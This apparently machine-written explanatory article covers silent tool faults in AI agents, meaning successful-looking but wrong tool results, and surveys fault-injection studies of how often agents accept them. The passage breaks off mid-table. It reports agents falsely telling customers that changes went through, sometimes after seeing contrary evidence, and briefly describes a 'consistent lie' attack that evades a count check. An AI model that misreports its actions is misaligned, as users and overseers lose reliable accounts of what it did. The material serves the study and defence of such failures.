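# Silent tool faults: AI agents acting on plausible but wrong tool results

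## Tool calls and how an agent learns that one has failed

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps. It uses a language model, which takes in and produces text, and tools, which are programs that fetch information or change something outside the model. A tool might query a database, search the web, edit a file or send an email. The agent bases its answer on what the tools return, so a tool failure can make the answer wrong. Many failures are easy to spot because the tool returns an error message or nothing at all. In a silent tool fault, the tool returns a result that looks normal but has the wrong content.

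Suppose a shop asks its agent how much it paid out in refunds in March. The shop's database holds 240 refunds dated March. The shop has paid 200 of them, at $25 each, so the correct answer is $5,000. The other 40 are unpaid. The agent cannot read the database directly, but it has a tool, `list_refunds`, that takes a month and a payment status and returns the matching refunds.

### One tool call from start to finish

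The model cannot run `list_refunds` or open the database. It can only write a request for the tool to be run. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, runs the tool calls and passes the results back.

People in the field use the word "harness" loosely. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, uses it only for the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". It also notes that makers of coding agents often use "harness" for everything except the model. Either way, an agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness is conventional code that checks what a programmer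 wrote it to check.

The harness first sends the model the shop's question about refunds, along with a description of each available tool. In OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, that description includes the tool's name, an explanation of when to use it, and a schema for its inputs. A schema formally specifies which fields a piece of data must contain and what type of value each one holds, such as a number, text or a list. The schema for `list_refunds` would require a month and a status.

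The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names `list_refunds` and fills in March and "paid". The harness reads the call, runs the matching code, and waits while that code queries the shop's server. Whatever comes back is the tool result. The harness then sends the model the whole record so far, meaning the question, the tool call and the result, and the model uses it to request another tool or write an answer. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer and requests no more tools, but it can also end because the model hits a length limit or refuses to continue.

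A model's context is the text it works from at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this text grows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness appends each tool's output to the existing prompt and queries the model again. Codex shortens the history only when it exceeds a set length. Until then, a refund list that arrives at the second step is still there at the tenth, and the model can use it at every step.

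The context also contains almost all the information the model can use. Its training may have given it general knowledge about shops and refunds, but its only information about this shop in March comes from the question and the tool results. The model cannot inspect the tool either. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only the schema the programmer supplied and the result of the call, never the tool's implementation. If the programmer wrote a limit of 100 records into `list_refunds` and left it out of the description, the model cannot find the limit by reading the code.

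### The error signal and the content

A tool result carries the content the agent wanted, such as a list, number or file, and an error signal that marks whether the call worked or failed. The signal takes a different form at each stage between the shop's server and the model.

On the web, the signal that a call has failed is a status code, a three-digit number that the server attaches to every reply under HTTP, the set of rules by which programs request data from web servers. Codes from 200 to 299 mean success and codes from 400 to 599 mean an error, according to MDN's reference page *HTTP response status codes*. The official list, IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, assigns 500 to an internal server error and 504 to a gateway timeout. Inside a program, the signal is usually an exception, which interrupts the normal flow of the code when an operation cannot continue.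 Between the harness and the model, it is often an error flag. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a result consists of content plus an optional field, `is_error`, which the programmer's code sets to true when the tool has failed. The guide's example of a normal result is "15 degrees", with no flag. Its example of a failure has the flag and a message that the weather service is unavailable, with HTTP code 500.

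Not every interface has an error flag. In OpenAI's guide, a tool's output is typically a string in any format the programmer chooses, such as JSON (a common text format for data with named fields), an error code or plain prose, and the model interprets it. The only sign of an error may then be some words in the output.

A server's 500 error becomes an exception in the tool's code, which must be written to catch the exception, set the error flag and add a message that the model can use. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, covers part of this process. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), distinguishes protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a service that is down or a date in the wrong format. A tool execution error is returned inside a normal result with the flag `isError` set to true, and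 the program on the model's side should show it to the model so that the model can correct itself. The specification also allows that program to pass on protocol errors, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for programmers who use the standard's TypeScript toolkit, describes them as errors "the model never sees". A failure that a program has detected may therefore still not reach the model.

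At every stage, the signal depends on some piece of software detecting a problem. A status of 200 means that the server completed the request as it interpreted it, and an error flag set to false means that the tool's code finished without reporting trouble. Neither shows that the content is correct. Under the 2026 specification, successful results carry a `resultType` field with the value "complete", as opposed to "input_required" for a call that needs more information before it can finish. This can mislead, because "complete" describes the call, and a list of refunds that stops halfway would carry the same value.

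Programs often also check the form of the content. A tool may publish a schema for its output as well as its input, and Model Context Protocol recommends that the receiving program validate results against it. The specification's example is a weather tool whose output must contain a numeric temperature, a text description of conditions and a numeric humidity. Software can reject a reply that has no humidity or gives the temperature as a word, but it will accept 22.5 degrees when the true temperature is 12.5.

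This limit is inherent in the method. JSON Schema is the most widely used schema language for such data, and the page *What is a schema?* in its guide explains that a schema describes the surface structure of data and cannot contain arbitrary code, so it cannot express certain relationships between data elements. According to the guide, validating complex data will probably need a second phase that checks meaning and is written in a general-purpose programming language. For the shop, a schema can require every refund to have a date and a numeric amount, but checking that a stated total equals the sum of those amounts takes a few lines of separate code.

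Programmers often stop after the first phase, mostly for practical reasons. One piece of code can check status codes, flags and schemas for every tool an agent has, without using any information about the task. A content check has to be written for a particular kind of result, and it needs something to compare that result with. The agent called `list_refunds` because it did not know which refunds the shop had paid. To test whether the reply is right, the harness would need another source showing that there should be 200.

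A programmer cannot always check a tool's result before the model uses it. When a tool such as web search runs on the model provider's own servers, the provider usually feeds the output back to the model before any response reaches the programmer's application, according to Anthropic.

### A timeout and a short list

Suppose first that the shop's server is overloaded. The harness sends the request, receives nothing for 30 seconds and gives up. It writes a result with the error flag set and the text "The refund service did not respond within 30 seconds." This is an explicit fault. The error message is now in the model's context, and the model can call the tool again, try another way to get the data, or tell the shop that it could not get the figure. It could also make up a total despite the error message.

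Now suppose the server is working normally and sends at most 100 records per reply (one of several ways a result can be cut short). It returns the first 100 paid refunds with HTTP status 200. The tool's code raises no exception, so the harness passes the list to the model as a success. The model multiplies 100 by $25 and reports that the shop paid out $2,500.

| | Timeout | Short list |
|---|---|---|
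| What the server does | Sends no reply in time | Sends the first 100 of 200 paid refunds |
| Status code | None arrives | 200, success |
| Error flag | True | False |
| Check against a schema | Nothing to check | Passes |
| Content that the model reads | A message about the timeout | 100 genuine refunds of $25 |
| Likely next step | Another attempt, or a report that the figure is unavailable | An answer of $2,500 |
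| Correct answer | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Every refund in the short list is real and the multiplication is correct, but half of the data is missing. A shop that had paid 100 refunds in March could have produced exactly the same reply. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) draws the same contrast for APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. A broken call is usually easy to see because the API returns an error, times out or sends malformed data. In a silent failure, the reply is well formed and the status is 200, but the number is wrong.

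### Testing agents with deliberate faults

Silent faults are hard to count in everyday use because nobody is likely to have the true total to compare with the agent's answer. Researchers therefore cause the faults themselves through fault injection, in which a tester corrupts a tool's result and records what the agent does next. For the shop, the tester would let `list_refunds` run as usual, delete half of the records before they reach the model, and leave the success flag unchanged. Because the tester knows that the answer is $5,000, they can count any other total as an error. The technique is much older than language models. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, traces it to research on dependable computing and notes that it is now used in chaos engineering, the practice of causing controlled failures in live services to find weak points before customers do.

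In Kraishan's test, a layer of code around the tools introduces one fault per trial, where a trial is one attempt by an agent at a task. Three of the four kinds of fault produce an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. The fourth is silent. The layer might shift a number by 20 to 60 percent, drop an item from a list or replace a field, while keeping the data type the same. It changes only what the agent receives. The underlying records stay correct and later calls work normally, so an agent that calls the tool again can get the right value.

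Other studies differ in realism and control. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, had agents work with real files, databases and a local web server, using eight tools and nine types of fault. *RITE* (2026), a test built around online shopping, inserts a plausible wrong value at a chosen point in the log of an agent's work. Two matching versions of the log have the correct value or an explicit failure at that point. Researchers can then compare how different agents respond to an identical error, which is difficult when each agent reaches the fault by a different path.

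All of these comparisons need runs in which nothing is wrong, because agents make mistakes with good data too. Suppose that an agent reaches the correct answer, $5,000, in 50 out of 100 trials with the short list (perhaps because it sometimes asks for the rest) and in 80 out of 100 with the full one. About 20 of the 50 wrong answers with the short list would probably have happened anyway, so the fault should not be blamed for all of them. Measuring whether agents notice faults also requires fault-free runs, because an agent that complained about every result would get a perfect score on a test containing only corrupted ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. In Kraishan's study, the model that judges whether an agent has treated a result as a problem also grades the fault-free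 trials, without knowing which trials are which.

A single fault-free run is not enough either, because a model's output varies between runs of the same task. A run with a fault can differ from a fault-free one for reasons unrelated to the fault. Kraishan therefore also compares fault-free runs with each other and uses their level of agreement as the baseline for the runs with a fault.

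## What makes a tool fault silent

The shortened refund list led the shop's agent to answer $2,500 instead of $5,000, and no error appeared at any point. A silent tool fault of this kind meets five conditions:

- The tool delivers the result as a success, with no error status, exception or error flag.
- The result has a valid form, with the fields and data types that the harness expects.
- The content is plausible. A shop could easily pay out $2,500 in refunds in a month, but it could not pay out minus $2,500.
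- The content is wrong in a way that matters to the task.
- Nothing in the result announces the problem.

Software can check the first two conditions, but it takes judgement to decide whether the content is plausible, whether an error matters and what counts as a warning. Researchers use different criteria for these decisions.

### Three definitions

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) compares a tool's actual output, o, with the ideal output for the task, o*. An error is critical when the distance between them, d(o, o*), exceeds a threshold, ε, beyond which the agent does worse on the task than it would have done with the ideal output. In the paper's example, a household robot's object detector labels a tomato as an apple. This matters if the task involves the tomato, but mislabelling a loaf of bread would make little difference to that task.

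The threshold depends on what the user wants. If the shop needs the refund total for its accounts, even an error of $25 matters. If the owner only wants to know whether refunds exceeded $4,000, a figure of $4,800 leads to the right answer but $2,500 does not.

Sun and colleagues call an error silent if no explicit signal comes with it, however odd the value looks. One of their tests uses a broken calculator that can return −25 when the answer is 25. In *RITE*, an online-shopping test, the wrong value must also be plausible, and malformed, impossible or plainly out-of-range values count as explicit failures. This excludes many of the easiest errors to spot, so an agent's scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

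*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, which introduces a checking system named SilentGuard, defines a silent failure as a response that has a success status but does not answer the agent's request and contains no sign of the problem. This definition leaves out the user's goal, so it includes errors that do not affect the task. Its practical advantage is that the harness has an exact record of every request, but only the user's words to show what the task requires.

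| | Sun and colleagues | *RITE* | The SilentGuard paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the result should match | The ideal output for the task | The correct value for the task | The request that the agent sent |
| Must the wrong value be plausible? | No | Yes | Not by definition |
| Errors that make no difference to the task | Harmless below the threshold | Excluded by design | Included |
| Correct reply to a mistaken request | An error, with the input as its source | Can count as an error | Not a failure |

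The definitions differ most over whether to count a tool that correctly answers a mistaken request. In 20 of *RITE*'s 167 cases, the testers put the wrong value into the input of a later tool call, so the tool that receives it may be working properly. The term "silent tool fault" is more useful if it is reserved for a result that fails to answer the request and also harms the task, because repairing or double-checking the tool will not help an agent that asked for the wrong thing.

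### Borderline cases

Whether a tool fault is silent depends on the text that reaches the model. Suppose the list of 100 refunds ends with the line "Showing 100 of 200 results" and the agent still answers $2,500. This fault is not silent, because the agent received a warning and overlooked it. If the harness had cut that line to save space, the same fault would be silent.

If the agent doesn't limit its request to paid refunds, the tool correctly returns all 240 refunds dated March, and the agent answers $6,000. This is the agent's own error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that write database queries. A query can run without errors but compute total revenue when the user asked for average revenue per customer.

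Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent makes a small mistake and the tool hides it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) sent four versions of one query to a commercial API, and all of them returned status 200. With the employee range written correctly as "51,200", the API returned 28,417 results. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no range. An agent that wrote "51-200" would be at fault for the format, but this is still a silent tool fault because the server discarded the range and reported success.

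Li and colleagues also replaced the job level "vp" with "vice_president" and got zero results. This is less clearly a fault, since the server may have searched for exactly the term it received. The SilentGuard paper treats a reply as correct if the API applies a misspelled value as given and finds nothing. An agent that gets zero results cannot tell whether no such people exist or the server did not recognise the term.

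Some wrong numbers leave the decision unchanged. In one *RITE* case, the average watch time is 64 seconds in one version and 77 in the other, and both exceed the 60-second threshold that the next step uses. The error is harmless for that decision, but it would become a silent fault if the threshold moved to 70 seconds or another step used the number itself. A language model acting as judge found that 21 of the 167 wrong values would not change the final output, even though the testers had chosen values that should matter.

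An answer can also be right by luck. Dutta and Moharir gave a model 100 database questions under three kinds of instruction, and it answered between 20 and 24 percent correctly. Between 46 and 59 percent of those correct answers came from queries that failed a check of the computation. The check compares each query with a reference query, so it may reject some valid alternatives. In the shop's case, an agent that ignores payment status gets the right total in any month when every refund has been paid, but the wrong total in March.

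A tool can also report a change it never made. If the shop asks its agent to pay the 40 outstanding refunds, and the payment tool returns "success" without paying them, the success message is the wrong content. This fault meets all five conditions. A reply of "request received" would be different because it may be true. An agent that takes it to mean "paid" has misread it.

An attacker who falsifies a result also causes a silent fault, since the definition does not depend on the cause. However, an attacker can also falsify the evidence that would expose the false result. SilentGuard's count check could not detect a constructed fault called a "consistent lie", in which an API gives false counts that all agree with one another.

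Finally, an agent may claim a success that no tool reported. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani studied 9,876 records of agents working on simulated customer-service tasks. In 45 to 48 percent of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something that the system's records showed it had not. In telecom, the figure was 3 percent. To the customer, these false claims look like the unpaid refunds, but one can't blame a tool without seeing what it returned.

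### Whether the agent could have known

A fault that meets all five conditions may be easy or impossible to discover, depending on what else the agent can check. If the agent has only `list_refunds` and cannot request more records, it may suspect that the list is incomplete but cannot confirm it. If it can also read the bank's record of payments, it can find the other 100 refunds.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, call an observation that can refute the wrong value "valid counterevidence". They set five requirements, which the refund case can illustrate:

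- Authority: the source must be at least as authoritative on the fact as the faulty result. The bank's record qualifies, and a shop assistant's guess does not.
- Entity: the observation must concern the same thing. Another branch's refunds cannot contradict this shop's list.
- Scope: it must concern the same state or request. February's payments say nothing about March, and a record read before an attempted change cannot show whether the change went through.
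- Independence: it must rest on information that the fault did not alter to match. A report compiled from the same shortened list would repeat the error.
- Sufficiency: it must be enough to contradict the wrong value, given what the agent already has available about the task and tools. Learning that 240 refunds have March dates is not enough, because 140 of them could be unpaid.

Information known only to the tester does not count as counterevidence, and neither do the agent's own statements. But counterevidence can arrive in the same result as the fault. In one *SSCBench* fault, the testers moved a round trip's return date earlier and left the outbound flight unchanged, so the dates contradicted each other. The agents used the wrong return date in all 149 runs that the researchers could assess.

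Timing matters too. He and colleagues compare when the counterevidence is complete with when the agent first uses the affected fact, for example in a message or tool call that depends on it. The evidence can be complete before that first use, after it, or not at all during the run.

In their airline example, a customer asks an agent to change a flight. The testers block the update but let the tool return "success", so the stored reservation stays the same. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and tells the customer that the flight has changed anyway. The false message is the same in both runs, but only the second agent had evidence of the failure in its context when it sent the message. An agent that never looked up the reservation would also send that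 message.

### What SSCBench found

*SSCBench* uses simulated airline and retail tasks. Besides the blocked change and the wrong return date, its faults include a wrong payment type and a wrong option for an ordered item. He and colleagues selected 30 cases of each and ran five agent configurations, built on models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, for 1,191 runs with a fault. They gave an agent a faulty version of a task only if it had already solved the fault-free version. They also required proof that an agent could discover each fault, by showing a permitted sequence of steps that reveals the counterevidence before the agent first uses the faulty result.

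The researchers say that an agent adopts a fault when it treats the wrong value as fact in a message or action. In their main analysis of the blocked change, agents adopted the false "success" in 101 of 141 runs. The agent eventually saw the unchanged reservation in 44 of those 101 runs, but in only 17 of them did it see it before first use. Adding up the results for the five agents gives the full picture:

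| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the false "success" |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| All | 141 | 101 |

The adoption rate was 72 percent overall, 30 percent in runs where the evidence arrived in time, and 100 percent in the rest. This comparison does not prove that early evidence caused the difference, because the agents decided when to look, and an agent that checks early may also be more careful in other ways.

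### When a test reports that an agent "fell for" a fault

An adoption rate measures how often a wrong value reached the agent's answers or actions, not how often the agent ignored evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the blocked change in every run that He and colleagues could assess. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked up the reservation in its 30 runs, and Terra usually looked it up too late, with timely evidence in only 2 of 25 runs. Their 100 percent adoption rates are therefore almost no evidence of how either model handles a contradiction it has already seen.

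Failing to check a result is still a weakness when the agent could have checked it, though it may need a different remedy. Removing a cue to read the reservation back cut the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number that adopted the wrong result rose from 76 to all 115. An agent's score can therefore depend on how the tools and instructions prompt it to check.

A test can also include faults that the agent could not discover. He and colleagues created such faults by altering the stored records to agree with the false results. The agent then adopted the blocked change in all 56 runs, up from 47, and the wrong item option in all 25, up from 22. With no contradiction left to find, a perfectly careful agent could have made the same mistake, so an adoption rate of 100 percent here is not evidence of carelessness.

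*RITE* leaves out stale values because the agent would lack the dated evidence needed to recognise them, and it ensures that calling the original tool again returns the correct value. The SilentGuard paper, by contrast, includes a fault in which a database matches any entry that begins with the requested word. The database returns only a count, and the counts for related queries remain consistent, so checks that rely on that database alone can miss the fault. A high adoption rate for this fault shows that it is dangerous, but judging whether the agent was gullible requires knowing what other sources it had.

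Agents that adopted a fault also differed in what they did later in the run. In 26 of the 27 runs where agents saw the unchanged reservation too late, they had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end, though this does not show that they undid any harm from their earlier messages. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came in time and the agent adopted the fault anyway, the agent was still endorsing the false claim at the end.

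## How often agents accept wrong results

In studies of agents that call tools themselves over many steps, the average rate of accepting wrong results ranges from 13 to 95 percent, mostly because the tests differ in what they corrupt and what they count. These studies followed 2024 work by Sun and colleagues, who used a broken calculator and a simulated household robot to test what a model does when a suitable tool returns a wrong answer. Earlier research on tool use had mostly tested whether a model could choose the right tool.

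### A broken calculator and a household robot

Sun and colleagues generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). They first measured how well five models solved them without a tool. Then they put a calculator's output in the prompt and told the models to refer to it. The output was correct in one version, and in the other they had replaced a digit, changed the number's length or flipped its sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. They did not warn the models that the calculator could be wrong.

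| Model | Correct answers without a tool (best prompt) | With a correct calculator | With a broken calculator | Correct decisions to accept or reject an output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% | 92% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% | 92% |

GPT-3.5 solved 85 percent of the problems by itself but only 23 percent with the broken calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong output and make up a justification for it. Accuracy fell much less for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

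The last column shows results from an easier task. The researchers mixed the 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each one, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-3.5 was right 79 percent of the time, so even if it accepted every correct output, it rejected 58 percent of the wrong ones. It could often recognize wrong numbers when asked to check them, but it still used such numbers when asked for an answer.

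The models rejected wrong outputs more often when more characters had changed, and the numerical size of the error mattered less. For example, changing 123 to 923 makes the number 800 too large but alters only one character. Rejection rates fell sharply for every model when the correct answer exceeded a million. The models also caught more errors in problems they could easily solve themselves, although the larger models caught most errors even in problems they had got wrong.

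In the robot experiment, the tools made their own mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject each output from an object detector and an action planner, given the robot's camera image and current task. Sun and colleagues reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses cases or flags too many. Without warnings or written reasoning, the two models scored 43 and 49 on the planner and 68 and 60 on the detector. They also rejected most detector outputs that contained no mistakes, so a model can do badly at this job by being too suspicious as well as too trusting.

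### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

In these experiments, a model saw one tool output at a time and did not choose the tool itself. Kraishan tested agents that had to carry out a whole task and notice the fault along the way. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard set of tests whose simulated services include a file system, a trading account and travel booking. In each task, the user makes several requests, and the agent works on each until it replies without calling a tool.

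Kraishan tested six models, in three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, and one that answers more directly. Each model attempted every task twice with no fault and twice with each of the four kinds of fault, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials repeated one pair's runs with an added instruction to check each result, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

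The judge model read one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also coded 100 trials by hand, and agreed with the judge on 86 percent of the 92 trials that both had coded. A finer scheme, with a separate category for agents that noticed something odd and explained it away, produced too much disagreement to use. The final measure therefore does not distinguish agents that acted on their doubts from agents that dismissed them.

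| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| A silently corrupted result | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

Agents detected all three kinds of explicit error 91 or 92 percent of the time, although the errors call for different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it needs a new plan if the tool no longer exists. The agents seem to have responded to the error message itself, which a silent fault doesn't produce.

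### False alarms

Agents reported a problem in 58.8 percent of trials where the tool returned a corrupted result, but the same agents also did so in 26.8 percent of trials where the result was correct. Some of the complaints about corrupted results would therefore have occurred anyway. The corruption raised the rate by 32 points.

If an agent complains without cause 26.8 percent of the time, whatever the tool returns, and its other complaints reflect genuine detection, then it detects about 44 percent of silent faults (32.0 of the remaining 73.2 percentage points) and about 88 percent of explicit errors. These rough estimates assume that the two kinds of complaint are independent, which cannot be determined from the study.

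The simulated services sometimes produce real errors, such as a refused login, and agents acknowledged 90 percent of those. Kraishan counted these acknowledgments as correct reactions and excluded them from the baseline. Some of the remaining 26.8 percent may be mistakes by the judge rather than unwarranted suspicion by the agents.

False alarms also make an agent's complaints less informative to the user. If 50 of 1,000 tool results were silently wrong, an agent with these rates would question about 29 of them and about 255 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one complaint in ten would be about a real fault.

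Other detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, a separate model used extra consistency queries to judge results. It flagged 82.4 percent of runs with a fault and 13.9 percent of runs without one.

### Reasoning models against their siblings

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its non-reasoning sibling on the same task and fault, which gave 450 pairs of trials. The reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but they changed their next action after the fault 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often, where recovery means ending with the simulated services in the same state as in the model's own fault-free run. The siblings' recovery rate was 2.4 points higher, a difference well within chance.

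These results are less clear-cut for each family:

| Reasoning model compared with its sibling | Noticed the fault | Changed its next action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.2 points lower | 4.3 points higher |
| DeepSeek | 4.0 points lower | 8.7 points higher |
| Qwen | 16.6 points lower | 17.8 points higher |

Only Qwen showed a statistically reliable difference on both measures. DeepSeek's difference in noticing could be due to chance, and Claude's disappeared under another reasonable analysis. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not run.

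The comparison pools all four kinds of fault, three of which come with an error message, so it does not measure silent faults alone. The judge also relied on what the agent said, so an agent that had doubts but didn't mention them was counted as not noticing. The study tested only three pairs of smaller or older models, in simulated services with a limit of 15 tool calls, so it cannot show how reasoning models behave in general. It does give a reason not to assume that the reasoning version of a model is safer.

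### Wrong values that reach the answer

An agent can express doubt and still give the wrong answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three kinds of tool: web search for factual questions, a second language model that summarised documents, and a code executor for arithmetic. Their adoption rate is the share of runs with a wrong tool result in which the wrong content also appeared in the final answer.

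| Tool | How the researchers corrupted the result | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% |
| Web search | A made-up name or an implausible number or date | 36.9% |
| Web search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% |
| Document summariser | One main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% |
| Document summariser | A false claim added to the correct ones | 27.3% |
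| Code executor | Numbers multiplied or divided by up to 2 | 35.5% |
| Code executor | Numbers multiplied or divided by 2 to 101 | 24.5% |

When a question asked for the German chancellor, for instance, the plausible wrong answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz and the unrelated one was "11". The researchers also reversed the sign in half of the code executor's problems, and the agents adopted those errors less often.

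Agents search for things they don't know, so believing a search engine is often sensible. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate for questions that the model could already answer correctly without a tool. For the plausible errors, this rate was 56.4 percent in web search, 26.8 percent with the summariser and 33.5 percent with the code executor. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading corrupted search results. The override rate also deals with a flaw in the search test, which would count a model as adopting an error if it named a former chancellor from its own outdated knowledge.

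The agents often showed signs of doubt. With the code executor, nearly every model made more tool calls when the output was wrong. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the code executor runs where these models adopted the wrong value, they mentioned a conflict 88 and 96 percent of the time and the correct value 73 and 64 percent of the time. Across the search and code executor tests, only 4.2 percent of the final answers that contained a wrong value warned the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and the rate without it was 1.5 percent.

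The SilentGuard paper cites this work for the claim that agents adopt corrupted results even when they question them. The evidence supports this, with two qualifications. First, the percentages cover only runs that ended in adoption, so they do not show how often agents that questioned a result went on to adopt it. The larger Qwen model adopted the wrong value in only 19 percent of its code executor runs, and it questioned the value and then adopted it in about 18 percent of all its runs with that tool. Second, models from other companies mentioned conflicts much less often. The two GPT models did so in 4 and 14 percent of their adopting runs with the code executor, though some doubts may be missing because their developer provides only summaries of their reasoning.

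In this study, the thinking versions of both sizes of Qwen adopted fewer plausible errors from all three tools than the versions without thinking. For the smaller model, the rate in web search fell from 82 to 63 percent. The apparent conflict with Kraishan may arise because the two studies counted different things. A model could reach a better answer by thinking without mentioning the fault.

In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2 percent of the wrong numbers from a code executor but only 1.8 percent when a user's message supplied the same outputs. This seems to show that agents defer more to tools than to users, though the two situations also differed in whether the agent had a tool to use. In web search, agents adopted about three-quarters of the wrong answers from either source.

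### Passing and lasting faults

In Kraishan's trials, a second call to the tool would have returned the correct value. Real faults often persist, and then a second call repeats the error. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a test called ToolMaze to separate these cases. They wrote 400 tasks that draw on 270 simulated tools, and ran each task in five versions. One version had no fault. In the other four, the fault was either explicit or silent, and it either passed after one call or lasted for the whole run.

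If the shop's short refund list came from a passing fault, a second call would return all 200 paid refunds. If the fault lasted, the agent would need another source, such as the bank's record, or would have to say that it could not give a total. ToolMaze counts each of these as a recovery when it fits the situation. Averaged over nine models, the recovery rates were:

| | Fault passes after one call | Fault lasts |
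|---|---|---|
| Explicit fault | 81% | 38% |
| Silent fault | About 28% | About 18% |

The silent figures are calculated from the gaps of 53.75 and 20.54 points that Zhu and colleagues report between explicit and silent faults. These results are for agents whose prompts warned that tools might fail and suggested ways to recover. Agents without the warning did worse.

Agents can fail to recover from a fault without having accepted the wrong result. They recovered from only 38 percent of the lasting explicit faults, even though the error message made those obvious, so much of the difficulty must lie in finding another way to do the task. The first column gives the clearest evidence on silent faults because agents only need to retry. Removing the error message in those cases cut recovery from 81 to 28 percent.

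### Do stronger models trust tools more?

The SilentGuard paper also states that stronger models can trust tool outputs more, citing *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026). Wang and Vemuri gave agents a tool that sorts research papers into 40 subjects using the citation links between them. The tool was already wrong in many cases, so they did not inject any faults. They measured how often the agent's answer matched the tool's.

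Among Qwen2.5 models, the match rose with model size, from 60 percent at 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 97 percent at 3 billion and 98 percent at 7 billion. The tool could also return a score indicating when its answer was likely to be wrong, but the largest model rarely saw that score because in 83 percent of cases it made only one tool call.

This is a narrow basis for a general claim. Nearly all of the rise came between the two smallest of these models, and all of them are small by current standards. The agents were instructed to gather evidence with tools before answering. Two models of similar size from other families, Mistral and OLMo, matched the tool's answer only 53 and 60 percent of the time, and departing from it made them less accurate. Following the tool was also often reasonable. For papers whose citation links mostly led to the same subject,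 the tool was right 71 percent of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model was right 42 percent of the time from the text alone.

Wang and Vemuri still consider the deference harmful, because an agent that looked up the subjects of linked papers reached 81 percent on the same group. But they gave that lookup tool to a separate agent, so the deferring agent could not have used it.

Other evidence mostly points the other way. GPT-4 coped much better than GPT-3.5 with the broken calculator, and Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, though not with every tool. But the stronger models were still far from reliable. In a smaller search test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible wrong answers, and between 33 and 40 percent of those that contradicted something the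 model had answered correctly without the tool.

In ToolMaze, recovery from faults improved slowly with model size. Across six models with published parameters, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 4.9 points in recovery, compared with 17.9 points in success on fault-free tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scaling alone will not solve the problem. They may be right, but the trend rests on six models that differ in more than size, and the recovery measure includes explicit faults as well as silent ones.

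### Why the rates differ between studies

Suppose the shop's agent receives the short list, writes "100 is a suspiciously round number" and then reports $2,500. Kraishan would count this as noticing the fault, Yang and colleagues would count it as adopting the wrong value, and in ToolMaze it would be a failure to recover. If the agent instead distrusted the list and guessed $4,000, it would not have adopted the wrong value, but its answer would still be wrong. A rate of wrong answers includes such guesses, along with ordinary mistakes unrelated to the fault.

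| Study | What the agent had to do | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Judge one calculator output | Correct decisions | 62–92%, where guessing gives 50% |
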